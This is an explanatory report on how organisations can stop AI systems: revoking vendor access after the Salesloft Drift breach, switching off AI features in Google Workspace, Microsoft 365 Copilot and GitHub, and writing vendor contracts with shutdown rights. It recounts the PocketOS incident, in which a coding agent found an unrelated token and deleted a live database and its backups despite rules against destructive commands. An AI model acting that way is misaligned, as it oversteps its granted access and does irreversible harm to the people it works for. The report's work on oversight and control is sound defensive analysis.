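Customers could cut off Drift's access themselves. Workday, which makes personnel and finance software, disconnected Drift and invalidated its tokens after learning of the problem on 23 August. Cloudflare disabled Drift's user account, revoked the ID and secrets that identified the application, and removed Salesloft's software from its systems, according to Decipher's *Cloudflare Details Salesloft Drift Breach* (2025). Either company could have done this two weeks earlier if it had known it needed to.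 The search company Elastic received no warning. It began investigating after the public disclosure and found one exposed email account.

Workday also had to find out which of its vendors used Drift. Drift was a fourth party in those connections, so Workday could not revoke the tokens itself and could only ask the vendors to do it.

Most of the delay came before anyone tried to intervene. Investigators later found that the intruder had been in Salesloft's account on the code-hosting site GitHub between March and June, according to Salesforce Ben's *Salesforce Re-Enables Salesloft Integrations Except Drift Following Hacks*. Salesforce restored its connections to Salesloft's other products on 7 September but kept Drift disabled. A platform can therefore cut off one product and leave the rest of a vendor's software connected, which is useful for any customer who is reluctant to lose all of it.

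### The PocketOS database deletion

Crane's company, PocketOS, makes software that car rental firms use for bookings and payments. The AI Incident Database dates the loss of PocketOS's database to 24 April 2026. A Cursor agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. When it ran into a mismatched credential, it searched for another token, found one in an unrelated file, and sent a single command to Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The command deleted the storage volume that held the live database and its backups, which Crane says took nine seconds.

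Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. That was fast, but still far too late for a stop button or revoking the token to help, because the agent had already finished. The formula for token life doesn't help in this case either, because a single action did all the damage.

Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms the main facts: the agent found a long-lived token on the user's machine, and Railway's system carried out the command as it would have any other. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, and Crane complains that every Railway token carried full powers, with no warning. Abdelwahab replies that Railway did offer narrower tokens, down to a single project, but concedes that the process for creating a token made the broadest one the easiest to choose. On either account, PocketOS did not know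 what the token could do, so nobody there would have thought to revoke it.

Some readers blamed PocketOS for giving the agent too much access. Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it," as quoted in Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*. An organisation planning how to stop an agent can list the logins it has given that agent, but an agent that can read files can also use any credentials they contain.

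Written rules did not prevent the deletion. Crane quotes a message in which the agent, asked to explain itself, listed the instructions it had broken, including one against destructive commands. A model's explanation after the event is poor evidence of why it acted, but the message does suggest that the agent had been given the rules. Crane concludes that the system receiving a command has to enforce such limits, using tokens with narrow permissions and a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself.

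Railway responded to the PocketOS incident by giving customers 48 hours to undo deletions made through its API, as announced in its *Changelog #0288* (2026). Its website already held deleted volumes for 48 hours before erasing them, but API deletions had taken effect at once. Another customer had lost a volume through the same command on 13 April, and a Railway employee explained in the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* that the data could not be recovered.

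A delay of this kind gives people time to detect the mistake before it becomes final. A faster off-switch could not have done this for PocketOS. How long the delay needs to be depends on how quickly somebody will notice the mistake. A missing database is obvious within minutes, but a wrongly approved claim can take longer to spot. The insurer's agent went wrong on a Friday evening and ran for 63 hours before anyone looked, so a 48-hour delay would have been too short. The insurer could hold large payouts for three working days, though honest claimants would wait longer for their money.

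### What remains after the agent has stopped

PocketOS first restored a backup that was three months old. The rental firms that used its software had no record of who was arriving to collect cars, and Crane spent a day helping them rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Recent subscribers were missing from the restored database, although the payment company was still charging them. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway could not say whether it could recover the rest of the data. It later did, so the harm turned out to be largely temporary.

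The Drift thieves searched the stolen records for passwords and keys to other services, including Amazon's cloud. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the data and replaced them all, though it had seen no suspicious use of them. Revoking Drift's access did not disable these tokens, because anyone with a copy could use them without going through Drift.

An agent can also leave behind things that keep working after it has been stopped. The payout agent might have set up a rule that forwards certain emails, scheduled a weekly payment or created a new key for a program it wrote. To find these, the insurer has to know everything the agent changed, and the vendor may not be able to provide that information. Staufer and colleagues found that only 10 of the 30 products gave users a detailed trace of the agent's actions.

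Logs in the insurer's own systems are a better source. The Drift thieves deleted the query jobs they had run in Salesforce, but Salesforce's logs were unaffected, so Larsen and colleagues could still advise customers to search them. An insurer that logs every change in its claims database and payment system can review the agent's actions one by one and reverse those it still can. This works only if the agent's account cannot edit the logs.

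## Switching off AI features built into other software

The insurer's customer records software has a button that drafts replies to complaints. Suppose the drafts start promising compensation that the policies don't cover. The insurer has no key to revoke, so an administrator finds a setting labelled "AI drafting" and turns it off, which removes the button from every screen.

That might be all the insurer needs. But the software may have been writing a draft for each complaint as it arrived, and it may still be doing so with no button to show the drafts. The administrator can't tell from the screen whether it is.

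### Four meanings of "off"

Switching off an AI feature can mean that users no longer see it, that they can't use it, that the software sends no data to the model, or that nobody keeps the data already sent.

| Meaning of "off" | What may continue | How a customer can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden from the screen | Use through a web address or another app | Open the feature by every other route |
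| Blocked for users | Processing in the background | Make a request from an ordinary employee's account |
| No data sent to the model | Storage of data sent earlier | Plant an invented fact and ask about it, and check network and usage logs |
| No data retained | Copies that people saved or sent on | Search the customer's own archives, and get the vendor's written confirmation |

Hiding an AI feature is separate from blocking it. Microsoft says that administrators of Microsoft 365 can unpin the Copilot Chat assistant from Outlook and Teams, but that employees can still open it at its web address. In *How to turn off Gemini in Gmail*, Ellis (2026) reports that the icon for Google's Gemini assistant stays in the inbox after Gemini is switched off, but sending it a message produces an error.

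Whether blocking users is enough depends on the harm. It is enough if the insurer's problem is bad drafts, because a draft that nobody can open can't mislead a customer. But it may not stop medical details from going to a company the insurer never approved.

Testing whether a block works is straightforward if the tester uses an ordinary account and tries every route to the feature. One account may not be enough, because Microsoft releases new Copilot features to some of a customer's users before the rest. Two colleagues can therefore get different results on the same day.

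Checking whether data still reaches the model is harder. Network logs help when the feature runs in a program on the insurer's own computers. *Turning off uninvited AI on corporate devices* (Kaminsky, 2026), a guide from the security company Kaspersky, lists web addresses that point to Copilot, Gemini or Apple's AI features when they appear in the logs. But if the records software runs on the vendor's servers, the complaints are already there, and the request to the model company leaves from those servers without passing through the insurer's firewall.

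In both cases, an organisation can test the setting with a planted fact. Someone enters a test complaint about a stolen harpsichord, waits for the setting to take effect, and then asks the assistant about harpsichords in every app that offers it. If any answer mentions the complaint, the assistant is still receiving the data. If none does, that is weaker evidence that the setting works, because the software might send the complaint to the model without using it in that reply.

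The insurer needs the vendor's records to rule that out, and these can lack detail. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft to Enable Anthropic Models by Default* (2025) criticised the lack of audit detail when Copilot's Researcher agent used Anthropic's models. In TechTarget's *What businesses really need from an AI off switch*, the consultant Robert Kirk recommends getting the history of the settings as well as their current state, and a written statement from the vendor covering the period in question.

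Turning off a feature doesn't necessarily delete its data. Anthropic keeps data from some of its advanced models in Copilot, mostly for up to 30 days (Constantin, 2026, *Claude goes on by default for UK Copilot users from 9 December*). Sometimes the customer's own rules keep the data. Retention policies in Google Vault, an archive for Workspace customers, override users' deletion of Gemini chats (Android Authority, *Google just made it harder to ditch the Gemini paper trail*). The retained chats would help an insurer investigate a run of bad drafts.

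### Google Workspace

Google Workspace, Google's office software, comes with Gemini on by default. Some customers can turn it off app by app, for instance disabling it in Gmail while keeping it in Calendar. Google lists this control for its Enterprise Standard, Enterprise Plus and Education Plus editions and for two education add-ons, but not for its Business editions.

Turning Gemini off in one app does not stop it from accessing that app's data through other apps. In Google's example, Gemini is off for Drive, but a user can still ask Gemini in Gmail about a Drive file and get an answer. An insurer that turned Gemini off in Drive to protect medical reports would have to turn it off in the other apps too.

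Administrators have separate switches for the standalone Gemini app, meeting notes, the video tool Vids and several other products. Turning off the Gemini app does not affect the AI features inside Gmail or Docs, so an administrator who searches the console for "Gemini" could easily turn off the wrong thing.

Another control covers Workspace Intelligence, which Google introduced in April 2026. Workspace Intelligence searches a customer's emails, files, calendars and chats so that Gemini can answer questions without the user supplying the background. Each of these sources is on by default, and a change may need up to 48 hours to take effect, according to Google's *Control Workspace Intelligence for generative AI features*. That maximum is far longer than Google's deleted API keys took to stop working in Leon's tests. An insurer with an urgent problem would have to plan for the delay, perhaps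 by telling staff not to use Gemini in the meantime.

After the 48 hours, Gemini no longer searches the source by itself, but it can still read a file that the user names or has open. The insurer should therefore run the harpsichord test twice, once with a general question and once naming the file. Business customers get this control, so an insurer with Business Standard can stop Gemini from searching Drive, although it has no switch for removing Gemini from Docs alone.

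Customers without app-by-app controls can instead turn off a broader setting called smart features, which Gemini in Workspace needs to work. Ellis notes that this also stops Gmail from suggesting text and from sorting mail into tabs, although the sorting existed long before Gemini. An office that relies on those functions has a reason to leave Gemini on.

New features come with their own settings. Digital Matters' *Gemini Defaults in Google Workspace* (2026), which draws on Google's announcements and help pages, describes four settings that changed in September. One starts Gemini's note-taker automatically in meetings of three or more people. It is on by default for Business Standard and Business Plus, and off by default for the larger Enterprise editions. Employees can still start the note-taker themselves when the setting is off.

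Another of the four lets Gemini connect to seven outside business applications, and can bring customer records and accounts into Gemini. If the insurer's records software were among the seven, AI could still reach the same complaints through Gemini after the vendor's drafting button was turned off.

### Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft sells Copilot as a paid addition to its office software, and includes the more basic Copilot Chat in most business subscriptions. The controls for Copilot Chat are in several places. One page in the administration centre controls whether it is pinned, and another, called Integrated Apps, controls who can use the Copilot app. Teams and the Edge browser have their own settings.

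Blocking Copilot in Integrated Apps goes further than unpinning it. According to Microsoft's instructions, the block covers the Copilot app, Outlook, Teams and the web version, for everyone or for chosen groups. A nearby setting for access to "Microsoft apps" doesn't affect Copilot, although it sounds as if it would.

In September 2026 the Microsoft 365 specialist Asböck tested the block and reported in *Disabling Copilot Chat and Work IQ Chat* that it turned off Copilot Chat for both paying and non-paying users. In organisations that haven't moved to Microsoft's newer app management, Copilot Chat stays visible in Teams but doesn't work. Asböck also saw error messages in places where Microsoft had apparently overlooked Copilot. These errors suggest that the block is real.

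The browser has to be configured separately. Kaminsky lists six Edge policies to change, one of which unexpectedly uses 1 instead of 0 for "off". Microsoft warns that using the sidebar policy to disable Copilot Chat in Edge entirely also disables every other app in the sidebar.

It is less clear how long this takes than at Google, because Microsoft's instructions for removing Copilot Chat give no timeframe. The best evidence comes from one administrator, Bereket (2026), who asked in *How to disable Copilot in Microsoft 365 for an organization* why Copilot still worked in Word and Excel after five attempts to remove it. Copilot stopped working about 24 hours later, with no further changes. Any of the five attempts might have worked, and the delay may differ at other organisations. But an administrator who tests a setting after ten minutes could wrongly conclude that it has failed and start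 changing others.

An administrator could instead block Copilot Chat at the firewall. Microsoft "doesn't recommend and cannot support" this, because Copilot Chat is so closely tied to the other applications that blocking its addresses may make them fail too. Kaminsky lists two addresses to block as an extra layer, but repeats Microsoft's warning. The insurer could cut its connection to a model reached through an API and lose only the model, whereas blocking Copilot Chat might also disable Outlook. Blocking it therefore makes sense only if the AI is doing more damage than a day without email would.

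### Copilot on GitHub

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, has its own Copilot for programmers. Most of its policies cover only people who get their Copilot licence from the customer, according to GitHub's *Blocking agentic features in your enterprise*. If the insurer turned Copilot off for its own programmers, a contractor with a personal plan or a licence from another company could still use Copilot's agent on the insurer's code.

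GitHub provides two further switches to close this gap. One blocks the Copilot agent that runs on GitHub's servers, and the other blocks automatic code review. Both apply to all the customer's *repositories* (the folders in which GitHub keeps code), whoever pays for the user's licence. They don't affect a copy of the code on the contractor's laptop, where the contractor could presumably still use Copilot or any other assistant.

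### Missing and belated switches

Some customers have no switch at all, or only one that is broader than they want.

| Feature | What the customer lacks | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Workspace Intelligence in Google's Essentials Starter and Individual editions | Any administrator control | Google's help page |
| Gemini inside Workspace apps in Business editions | A switch for each app | Google's help page and customers' complaints |
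| Copilot Chat in the Copilot app's menu | A way to unpin it, though blocking is possible | Microsoft's instructions |
| Apple's AI features on managed devices | One switch for everything | Kaminsky's guide |

In 2025, administrators using Google's Business editions complained in the forum thread *Ability to disable Gemini Features for Customers on Business SKU* that Gemini had appeared in their staff's apps and they had no way to remove it. Several then got the missing control by opening a support ticket. One customer couldn't do this because their older plan came without support. These are users' accounts, and Google may no longer grant such requests, but they show that the control existed and that Google had chosen not to show it to those customers.

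Microsoft added a switch to Teams in July 2026, after what *Microsoft makes major Teams AI U-turn following user revolt* (Moore, 2026) describes as a backlash. The switch lets meeting organisers with the right licence turn off Copilot, the AI meeting assistant Facilitator and the automatic recap, according to *Teams now lets organizers easily shut down Copilot, Facilitator, and Recap* (Endicott, 2026). Because the organiser controls the switch, an employee of the insurer who joins another firm's meeting would have to ask that firm to turn the features off.

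### Settings that change after the customer has chosen

An administrator who has found and tested the right switch may still have to return to it later. Microsoft's treatment of Anthropic's Claude models is the clearest example. Anthropic is a fourth party for Copilot customers, which means it handles their data under Microsoft's contracts. It does so only if a setting in the administration centre allows it.

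| Date in 2026 | Change to the default | Customers affected |
|---|---|---|
| 7 January | Claude goes on across Copilot | Most businesses outside the EU, the UK and the EFTA countries, such as Norway |
| 4 May | A second setting puts Claude on in Excel and PowerPoint | Those in the EU, EFTA and the UK |
| 9 December | The main setting goes on | Those in the EU, EFTA and the UK that have made no choice |

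According to Microsoft, the January change replaced an older opt-in, and European customers who had already opted in had to do so again. That mistake at least erred on the side of caution, but the May change did not. *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint on by Default*, itelio's copy of Microsoft's notice, describes the second setting as on by default, depending on capacity, even for customers whose main Anthropic setting was off. An administrator who checked only the main setting would have believed that Claude was off everywhere.

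In *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary*, the Microsoft executive Lamanna (2026) wrote on 5 November that the main setting for these models was "disabled by default" in the EU and EFTA. Nine days later, Topedia Blog's *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (2026) reported that Microsoft would enable the models there on 9 December unless an administrator had explicitly disabled them. An organisation that has left the setting off by default will therefore get Claude unless an administrator selects "No users" before then. Customers can still turn the models off afterwards.

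Even a setting that an organisation chose deliberately may not last. Some customers had allowed Claude only in the office apps, an option that Microsoft is retiring. ChangePilot's *Microsoft 365 December 2026 Updates*, a software vendor's summary of the notices, reports that these customers will move to "All users", which gives Claude a wider role than they agreed to.

When a vendor retires a model that a customer has approved, the customer can end up using a replacement it has not reviewed. According to KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Model Retirements*, GitHub is retiring ten Copilot models by 18 December, and the replacements switch on by default unless an administrator has turned that default off.

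Vendors can avoid this, as Google did when it moved the controls for its Gemini Enterprise product in April 2026 and carried customers' existing settings over to the new page. But Google warns that data sources that are optional for an AI feature today may become essential later, so a customer that keeps a source off may lose the feature. Administrators would do well to record each setting with its date, select "off" explicitly even where it is the default, and repeat the harpsichord test after major updates.

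### The confidential emails and the European Parliament

Organisations can label an email as confidential and set rules that stop Microsoft 365 Copilot from processing it. In early 2026, a fault let Copilot Chat summarise labelled emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders, even though customers had set the rules correctly. Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards* attributes this to a code error. Inboxes were unaffected, but the sent messages could include earlier emails from other people in the same thread, as TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* points out.

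*Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security* (Willing, 2026) reports that the fault came to light on 21 January. *Microsoft Copilot Was Reading 'Confidential' Emails for a Month* (Intelligibberish, 2026) reports that Microsoft confirmed it on 18 February and stated that a fix was in place and that nobody had seen information they weren't already authorised to see.

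Microsoft's reply addresses who saw the emails, but the customers' rules covered what the AI could process, and the setting had failed to enforce them. Planting a fact in a sent message or a draft would have revealed the problem, but planting it in the inbox would not have.

On 16 February, the European Parliament's technical support desk told members that it had disabled built-in AI features on their work devices as a precaution. Some of the features sent data off the device for tasks that it could have done locally, and the Parliament did not yet know how much data was going to service providers. The desk considered it "safer to keep such features disabled" until that was clear, according to the Politico report quoted in the forum thread *EU Parliament blocks AI tools over cyber, privacy fears*.

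The press accounts all rest on that internal email, but they differ on which devices the order covered. Digital Watch's *AI features disabled on MEP tablets amid European Parliament security concerns* mentions only tablets and notes that apps from other companies were mostly unaffected. Computing's *European Parliament switches off AI features over data fears* includes laptops and calls the measure temporary. The Parliament would not say which features it had disabled, so outsiders cannot check which of the four meanings of "off" it achieved.

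The Parliament could give such an order because it manages the devices. An employer that manages its staff's iPhones could do something similar, but would have to turn off Apple's features one at a time. Kaminsky lists ten settings for this. An insurer has no such control over AI that runs on its software vendor's servers. If it can't find out what its records software sends, the equivalent step is to stop using that software, or at least to keep medical details out of it.

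### The broker-dealer's unread emails

Kirk also told TechTarget about a large broker-dealer, a firm that trades securities for its clients and for itself. The firm's staff had spent months agreeing on a list of words and phrases for a system that flagged emails for review. The firm then added a language-processing product to that system. When someone enabled the product's function for finding associated language, the system began to flag emails well beyond those the approved list covered. "What went into production was not what had been reviewed," Kirk said.

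The system flagged millions of emails, far more than the staff could read. The firm shut it down, but somebody still had to review the emails it had already flagged, because any of them might have contained a real violation. If, for example, there were 2 million flagged emails and 50 reviewers who could each read 400 a day, the backlog would take 2,000,000 ÷ (50 × 400) = 100 working days to clear. During that time, new emails would also need checking by some other means.

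Kirk doesn't name the firm, and no other account of the case confirms the details, but the problem is plausible for any AI that creates work for people. In this case, the fallback has to cover the backlog as well as the new emails. A separate switch for the language-association function might have spared the firm part of the problem by letting it go back to the approved list on the first day and keep the system running. Kirk recommends narrower controls like this rather than a single switch for a whole product.

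The insurer could face a smaller version of the same problem. Turning off the drafting button stops new drafts, but customers may already have letters promising them money.

### On by default or by consent

Google and Microsoft give practical reasons for turning AI on without asking. Google's *Introducing Workspace Intelligence, with admin controls* (2026) recommends leaving every data source on because the AI features work best that way and users don't have to supply the background each time. Lamanna argues that a choice of models lets employees use the one that suits the task, within one set of security and administrative controls. These arguments have some merit, since an employee who can't find a good assistant at work may paste the complaint into a personal one, which the insurer can neither see nor stop.

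Advocates of consent base their argument on the customer's original decision to buy the software. The insurer checked the records software before it signed, including where the data went. A new AI function can send that data to another company or country. Henkel, the head of security at the software company SolarWinds, describes this in TechTarget's article as exposure "inside a product a customer already vetted and trusts". Aelin Golsarry, a business adviser, argues in the same article that a vendor shouldn't make that decision for the customer just because the function is in the next release. A contract can require the vendor to ask before turning the function on.

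Requiring consent also makes a feature easier to switch off later. If somebody at the insurer had to turn on the drafting button, somebody there knows that it exists and where the setting is. If the button is on by default, the insurer may learn of it only from a customer complaint, and then have to find the setting. The drawback of requiring consent is that useful features stay off until an administrator enables them, which may never happen in a small firm.

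Vendors already ask for consent in some places. As of early 2025, Google left smart features in Gmail, Chat and Meet off for organisations in Europe and Japan, and asked users to choose if their administrator had not, according to Google's *Turn on or off Gmail, Chat, and Meet smart features and personalization*. Google's automatic meeting notes are also off by default for Enterprise customers. They are on by default for Business customers, which are generally smaller firms and probably the least likely to have someone assigned to read update notices.

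## What the contract lets the customer stop

If no setting stops the vendor from processing complaints behind the drafting button, the insurer has to rely on the contract.

Robert Kirk, the consultant who described the broker-dealer's unread emails, told TechTarget that a vendor can remove or rename a setting in the next release without breaking any agreement, while a contractual commitment about customer data "continues to apply". But such a commitment is hard to get. The main business terms of OpenAI, Google Cloud and Microsoft, like Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, let the provider cut off a customer on several grounds but don't oblige it to halt anything at a customer's request.

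### Four sets of standard terms

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google Cloud | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider may suspend | For legal reasons, a breach or a security emergency | For a risk to the service, a breach, legal reasons, much higher costs or the loss of a supplier | For a policy breach left uncorrected for 24 hours, or at once in more serious cases | For a policy breach, usually after notice |
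| Customer may leave | When the term ends, after an uncorrected breach, or after certain downgrades | At any time, with notice | At any time, with written notice | As its own licensing agreement allows |
| Notice of changes | An email if an update materially reduces what the service does | 30 days for most new terms | 30 days for most new terms, 12 months before ending a service | Terms stay fixed for the subscription, except for new features |
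| Fees during a stop | Any minimum commitment | Charges already run up | Charges already run up, and any commitment | Charges already run up, and whatever the licensing agreement requires |
| Duty to halt on request | None in the main terms | None in the main terms | None in the main terms | None in the main terms |

Microsoft's terms cover its office software as well as the models it rents out, so they also apply to customers who have a problem with Copilot. The OpenAI column is based on the company's May 2025 agreement. OpenAI has since issued a version dated January 2026, but ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, quotes the same exit and refund clauses from it in *OpenAI Business Terms*.

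Anthropic may suspend a customer for reasons unrelated to the customer's behaviour, including when a supplier cuts Anthropic off or when serving that customer becomes much more expensive. It will try to give written notice, but accepts no liability for the consequences of a suspension. Microsoft promises to suspend service only as far as reasonably necessary. It also requires customers to design their applications so that an interruption doesn't make people less safe, which in practice means having a fallback.

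Google widened its powers in September 2026. It may now suspend customers who pay by methods such as bank transfer if it reasonably decides that they might not pay, and it may end the agreement immediately if it judges that a customer's breach can't be fixed (ConductAtlas, 2026). ConductAtlas' *Google Cloud Terms* describes another revision in October that applied Google's usage restrictions to AI agents. An agent that broke those restrictions could therefore give Google a reason to suspend the insurer, but Google would decide whether and when to do it.

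Suspension rights like these are common. ConductAtlas' *Unilateral Suspension Right* reports them at 250 of the 343 platforms it follows. The figure is only a rough guide, because the category is broad enough to include a company's right to cancel memberships.

The duties to stop on request in OpenAI's agreement fall on the customer. If an employee of the insurer breaks the rules or causes a security emergency, OpenAI can ask the insurer to suspend that person's account, and can suspend it itself if the insurer is slow. If OpenAI expects a claim that its service infringes someone's copyright or patent, the customer has to follow reasonable instructions, including to stop using the service. An insurer that wanted OpenAI to have a duty to stop on request could borrow much of this wording.

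### Leaving a service and making a supplier stop

A customer can normally stop using a service without permission. Google Cloud states that a customer "may stop using the Services at any time", and the other companies have no practical way to make a customer send requests. Customers can also stop their own staff from using a service. Under OpenAI's *Service Terms*, for example, administrators of a company's ChatGPT workspace may be able to suspend a user's access.

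A customer can usually stop a model it reaches through an API by no longer using it, except for batches and background jobs. The vendor-hosted payout agent can keep running without the insurer's staff, so the insurer must either block it at the insurer's own systems or have a right to make the vendor act.

The standard terms give customers some rights over their data. Anthropic must promptly destroy a customer's confidential information on request, including prompts and the model's answers, except for backups and anything the law requires it to keep. All four companies also attach a data-processing agreement to their terms. EU law requires a company that handles personal data for a customer to follow the customer's documented instructions, so the insurer would have a good basis for ordering a supplier to stop processing medical reports. It is much less clear that the insurer could use this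 right to stop an agent from approving payments.

To use a contractual right, a customer also needs someone at the provider to receive the request. Anthropic and Google each give an email address for formal notices. A notice to Anthropic takes effect when Anthropic receives it, and one to Google Cloud counts as received when the customer sends it. These addresses are fine for ending an agreement, but neither company promises that anyone will read a message outside office hours. A customer with an urgent problem needs a telephone number, an engineer who answers it and a way to prove who is calling.

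If the supplier refuses, formal dispute resolution is slow. Before arbitration, the parties must try to settle the dispute informally, for up to 60 days under OpenAI's terms and 45 under Anthropic's. Anthropic's terms let either side seek a court order in the meantime, but even an urgent order would probably take days, and the faulty agent might finish its work in an afternoon.

### Fees and liability during a stop

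Stopping is cheap for a customer who pays per request, but it can be expensive for one who has committed to a minimum spend in return for a discount. Suppose, with invented figures, that the insurer has committed to spend €600,000 with OpenAI over a year and pays €50,000 a month. After four months it switches off its summary tool because the model leaves out previous injuries.

unpaid commitment = €600,000 − (4 × €50,000) = €400,000

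Under OpenAI's terms the insurer still owes the €400,000. If the agreement ends early, the whole sum falls due immediately, unless the insurer ended it for cause. Bad summaries may not count as cause. OpenAI guarantees that its services will broadly match their documentation, but not that the output will be accurate, and it makes customers responsible for checking it.

Leaving used to be simpler for some customers. Under OpenAI's *Business Terms*, anyone without a committed term could end the agreement at any time by deleting their account. OpenAI replaced those terms on 31 May 2025, according to the forum post *New OpenAI Services Agreement* (2025).

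Some companies treat fees during a stop more generously. Leonardo AI, an image generator, charges no subscription fee while a subscription is paused, according to a clause quoted by ConductAtlas (2026). If Microsoft ends a service for regulatory reasons, it credits the customer for the period already paid for. By contrast, OpenAI's *Service Credit Terms* allow it to cancel a customer's prepaid credit when it suspends or ends their use of the service. ConductAtlas also reports that Google may bill some customers who act dishonestly or try to avoid fees for a full month, even for accounts they have already disabled, but an ordinary emergency stop wouldn't trigger that charge.

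The insurer is unlikely to recover its losses from the provider. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all limit their total liability, with some exceptions, to what the customer paid over the previous 12 months. In this example, the cap would be the €200,000 already paid, which is about 7 per cent of the loss if the faulty summaries led to €3 million in wrong payouts. All three also exclude indirect losses, and a provider could well argue that payouts decided by the insurer's own staff were indirect.

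### How a shutdown clause fails

A customer with enough bargaining power can ask for its own clause. Suppose the insurer's lawyers get the payout agent's vendor to promise that it "will promptly suspend the AI system at the customer's reasonable request in the event of a material malfunction". The two sides could still argue over nearly every word, so the clause is a less reliable off-switch than it sounds.

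| Part of the clause | Vague wording | Firmer wording |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "a material malfunction" | The customer reasonably suspects harm, whether or not it can show a fault |
| Who may invoke it | "the customer" | Named roles with deputies, and an agreed way to confirm identity |
| Response time | "promptly" | 30 minutes, at any hour, from the call until the agent's work has ended |
| Scope | "the AI system" | The agent, its queue, its schedules and any supplier working on its tasks |
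| Evidence | "reasonable records" | Logs, instructions, settings and model version, from a month before the fault |
| Restart | "once resolved" | After the customer approves it in writing |
| Remedy for delay | "all available remedies" | A fixed sum per hour outside the liability cap, and a right to leave without further fees |

The trigger matters most at the start, when little is known. A wrongly approved claim looks like any other approved claim to the vendor's engineers, who may see no errors and ask for proof of a malfunction. The agent would keep paying claims while the two companies discussed it. Vendors can fairly object to a trigger based on suspicion alone, because a customer could use it carelessly or as leverage in a price dispute. The insurer could meet this objection by agreeing to pay the vendor's costs for any stop that proves unreasonable.

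If the clause doesn't name the people who may use it, the vendor's night engineer has to decide whether the caller can speak for the insurer. A cautious engineer will wait for a director, but a less careful one might obey an impostor, as the agent in Perez's example did. The insurer could let its duty staff order a pause and allow only the claims director to order anything longer.

The contract should specify when a response time ends as well as when it starts. "Respond within 30 minutes" might mean only that someone answers the phone. Confirmation that the vendor has sent the stop command isn't enough either, as Liu and colleagues' test showed. The response time should run until the vendor has checked that the queue is empty and the agent has lost its access.

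The phrase "the AI system" might cover only the agent's program, which would exclude a repair firm's agent already preparing an estimate or a model company processing a batch. The phrase can also be too broad, since the vendor can't reasonably switch off a model for one customer if it serves all of them. The clause should therefore require a halt to all work done for the insurer.

Stopping a system by ending the contract can destroy evidence. If the insurer ends its agreement with OpenAI, OpenAI will normally delete the insurer's content within 30 days. This protects confidential medical reports, but it also removes material that investigators may need. The insurer should therefore pause the service and copy the records before deciding whether to leave.

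The contract needs a separate condition for restarting, because otherwise the supplier will decide when the problem is over. Google Cloud lifts a suspension when the circumstances behind it have been resolved, which is sensible when Google ordered the stop. But if the insurer ordered it, the vendor might fix one bug and restart the agent before the insurer has staff ready to check the first payments.

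Without a specific remedy for delay, the insurer would have to prove how much each late hour had cost it, and the general liability cap would apply. A fixed sum removes the need for that proof, but it doesn't recover the wrong payments. It mainly gives the vendor a reason to keep someone on duty.

### What buyers ask for

Some companies are already asking AI vendors for kill-switch clauses, according to TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, an interview with Nikki Bhargava, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith. The interview was about a bill that would require large developers to be able to shut down their systems, but Bhargava doesn't expect customers to wait for it. Legislation moves slowly and sometimes sets only a minimum, so companies look at their own risks.

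Bhargava's explanation is that large companies don't always know when a vendor has turned on an AI function, and they can't shut down a machine in another company's building. Bhargava sums up their position as "I need to be able to make it stop." Liability adds to the pressure. Some US states won't accept a deployer's defence that it didn't control the model, so a customer may be liable for a system that only its vendor can stop.

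A right to halt a system also creates work for the customer. Bhargava advises companies to decide in advance when they would slow it down and when they would turn it off, so they can limit the harm without crippling a product they have paid for.

TechTarget reports that buyers also ask for a right to have AI functions disabled, a right to approve certain new ones before a vendor adds them, the names of the companies supplying the models, limits on the use of customers' data, and a right to audit. These terms could make a stop possible or unnecessary. Jeet Pattanaik, founder of the AI company Glokal AI, reports that buyers are starting to get legally binding statements about how vendors handle AI and data.

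The standard terms fall well short of these requests. OpenAI offers an independent auditor's report on its security once a year, which is useful but wouldn't let the insurer check whether a particular feature was still processing complaints. Microsoft can set new terms when it introduces new features. In June, it removed the terms specific to each model company from its main contract for certain Azure models and pointed customers to a documentation page (*Summary of Changes*, 2026). The page is easier to update, but a customer that wants a fixed list of suppliers should attach one to its own agreement.

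TechTarget's articles give no figures for how often vendors accept such requests. Signed contracts are usually confidential, and published terms are only the starting point for negotiation, so they reveal little about the final agreement. An EU insurer has some extra leverage because financial rules already require certain exit terms.

### What public buyers have obtained

One negotiated contract is public. On 30 April 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for US federal agencies, approved a special version of OpenAI's agreement.

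| Subject | OpenAI's commercial terms | The version for federal agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Suspending the whole service | Allowed for any breach of the agreement or policies | Allowed only for legal reasons or a security emergency, and only as long as reasonably necessary |
| Ending a service the customer has bought | No specific refund | A refund of unused fees |
| During a dispute | No promise to continue | OpenAI keeps performing |
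| Minimum commitment | Can't be cancelled, with limited exceptions | Can be cancelled under two federal procurement clauses |

Most of these changes protect agencies from losing the service, and only the last one makes it easier for them to stop it. One of the two procurement clauses lets the government end all or part of a contract for its own convenience. Under the clause's long-standing wording, the contractor must then stop work immediately and make its suppliers and subcontractors stop too. This is very close to what the insurer wants, and it covers fourth parties, but it ends the work permanently and so is poorly suited to a temporary pause.

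The terms that Google (2026) filed for British public buyers are also mostly about keeping the service available. Google promises both these buyers and its commercial customers 12 months' notice before it discontinues a service, unless it offers a similar replacement.

### The contract as an off-switch

A contract can outlast a software update, as Kirk says, but standard terms change too. Google published six versions of its cloud terms between February and October 2026, according to the dates on ConductAtlas and its page on the Google Cloud terms. Microsoft revised its terms on the responsible use of AI four times that year, though it described two of the revisions as minor, and existing subscribers generally keep the terms they signed up to. A customer can protect a shutdown clause by putting it in the order form, the document that lists what it has bought. At Google Cloud, the order form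 takes precedence over the general terms, and only the data-processing agreement takes precedence over it.

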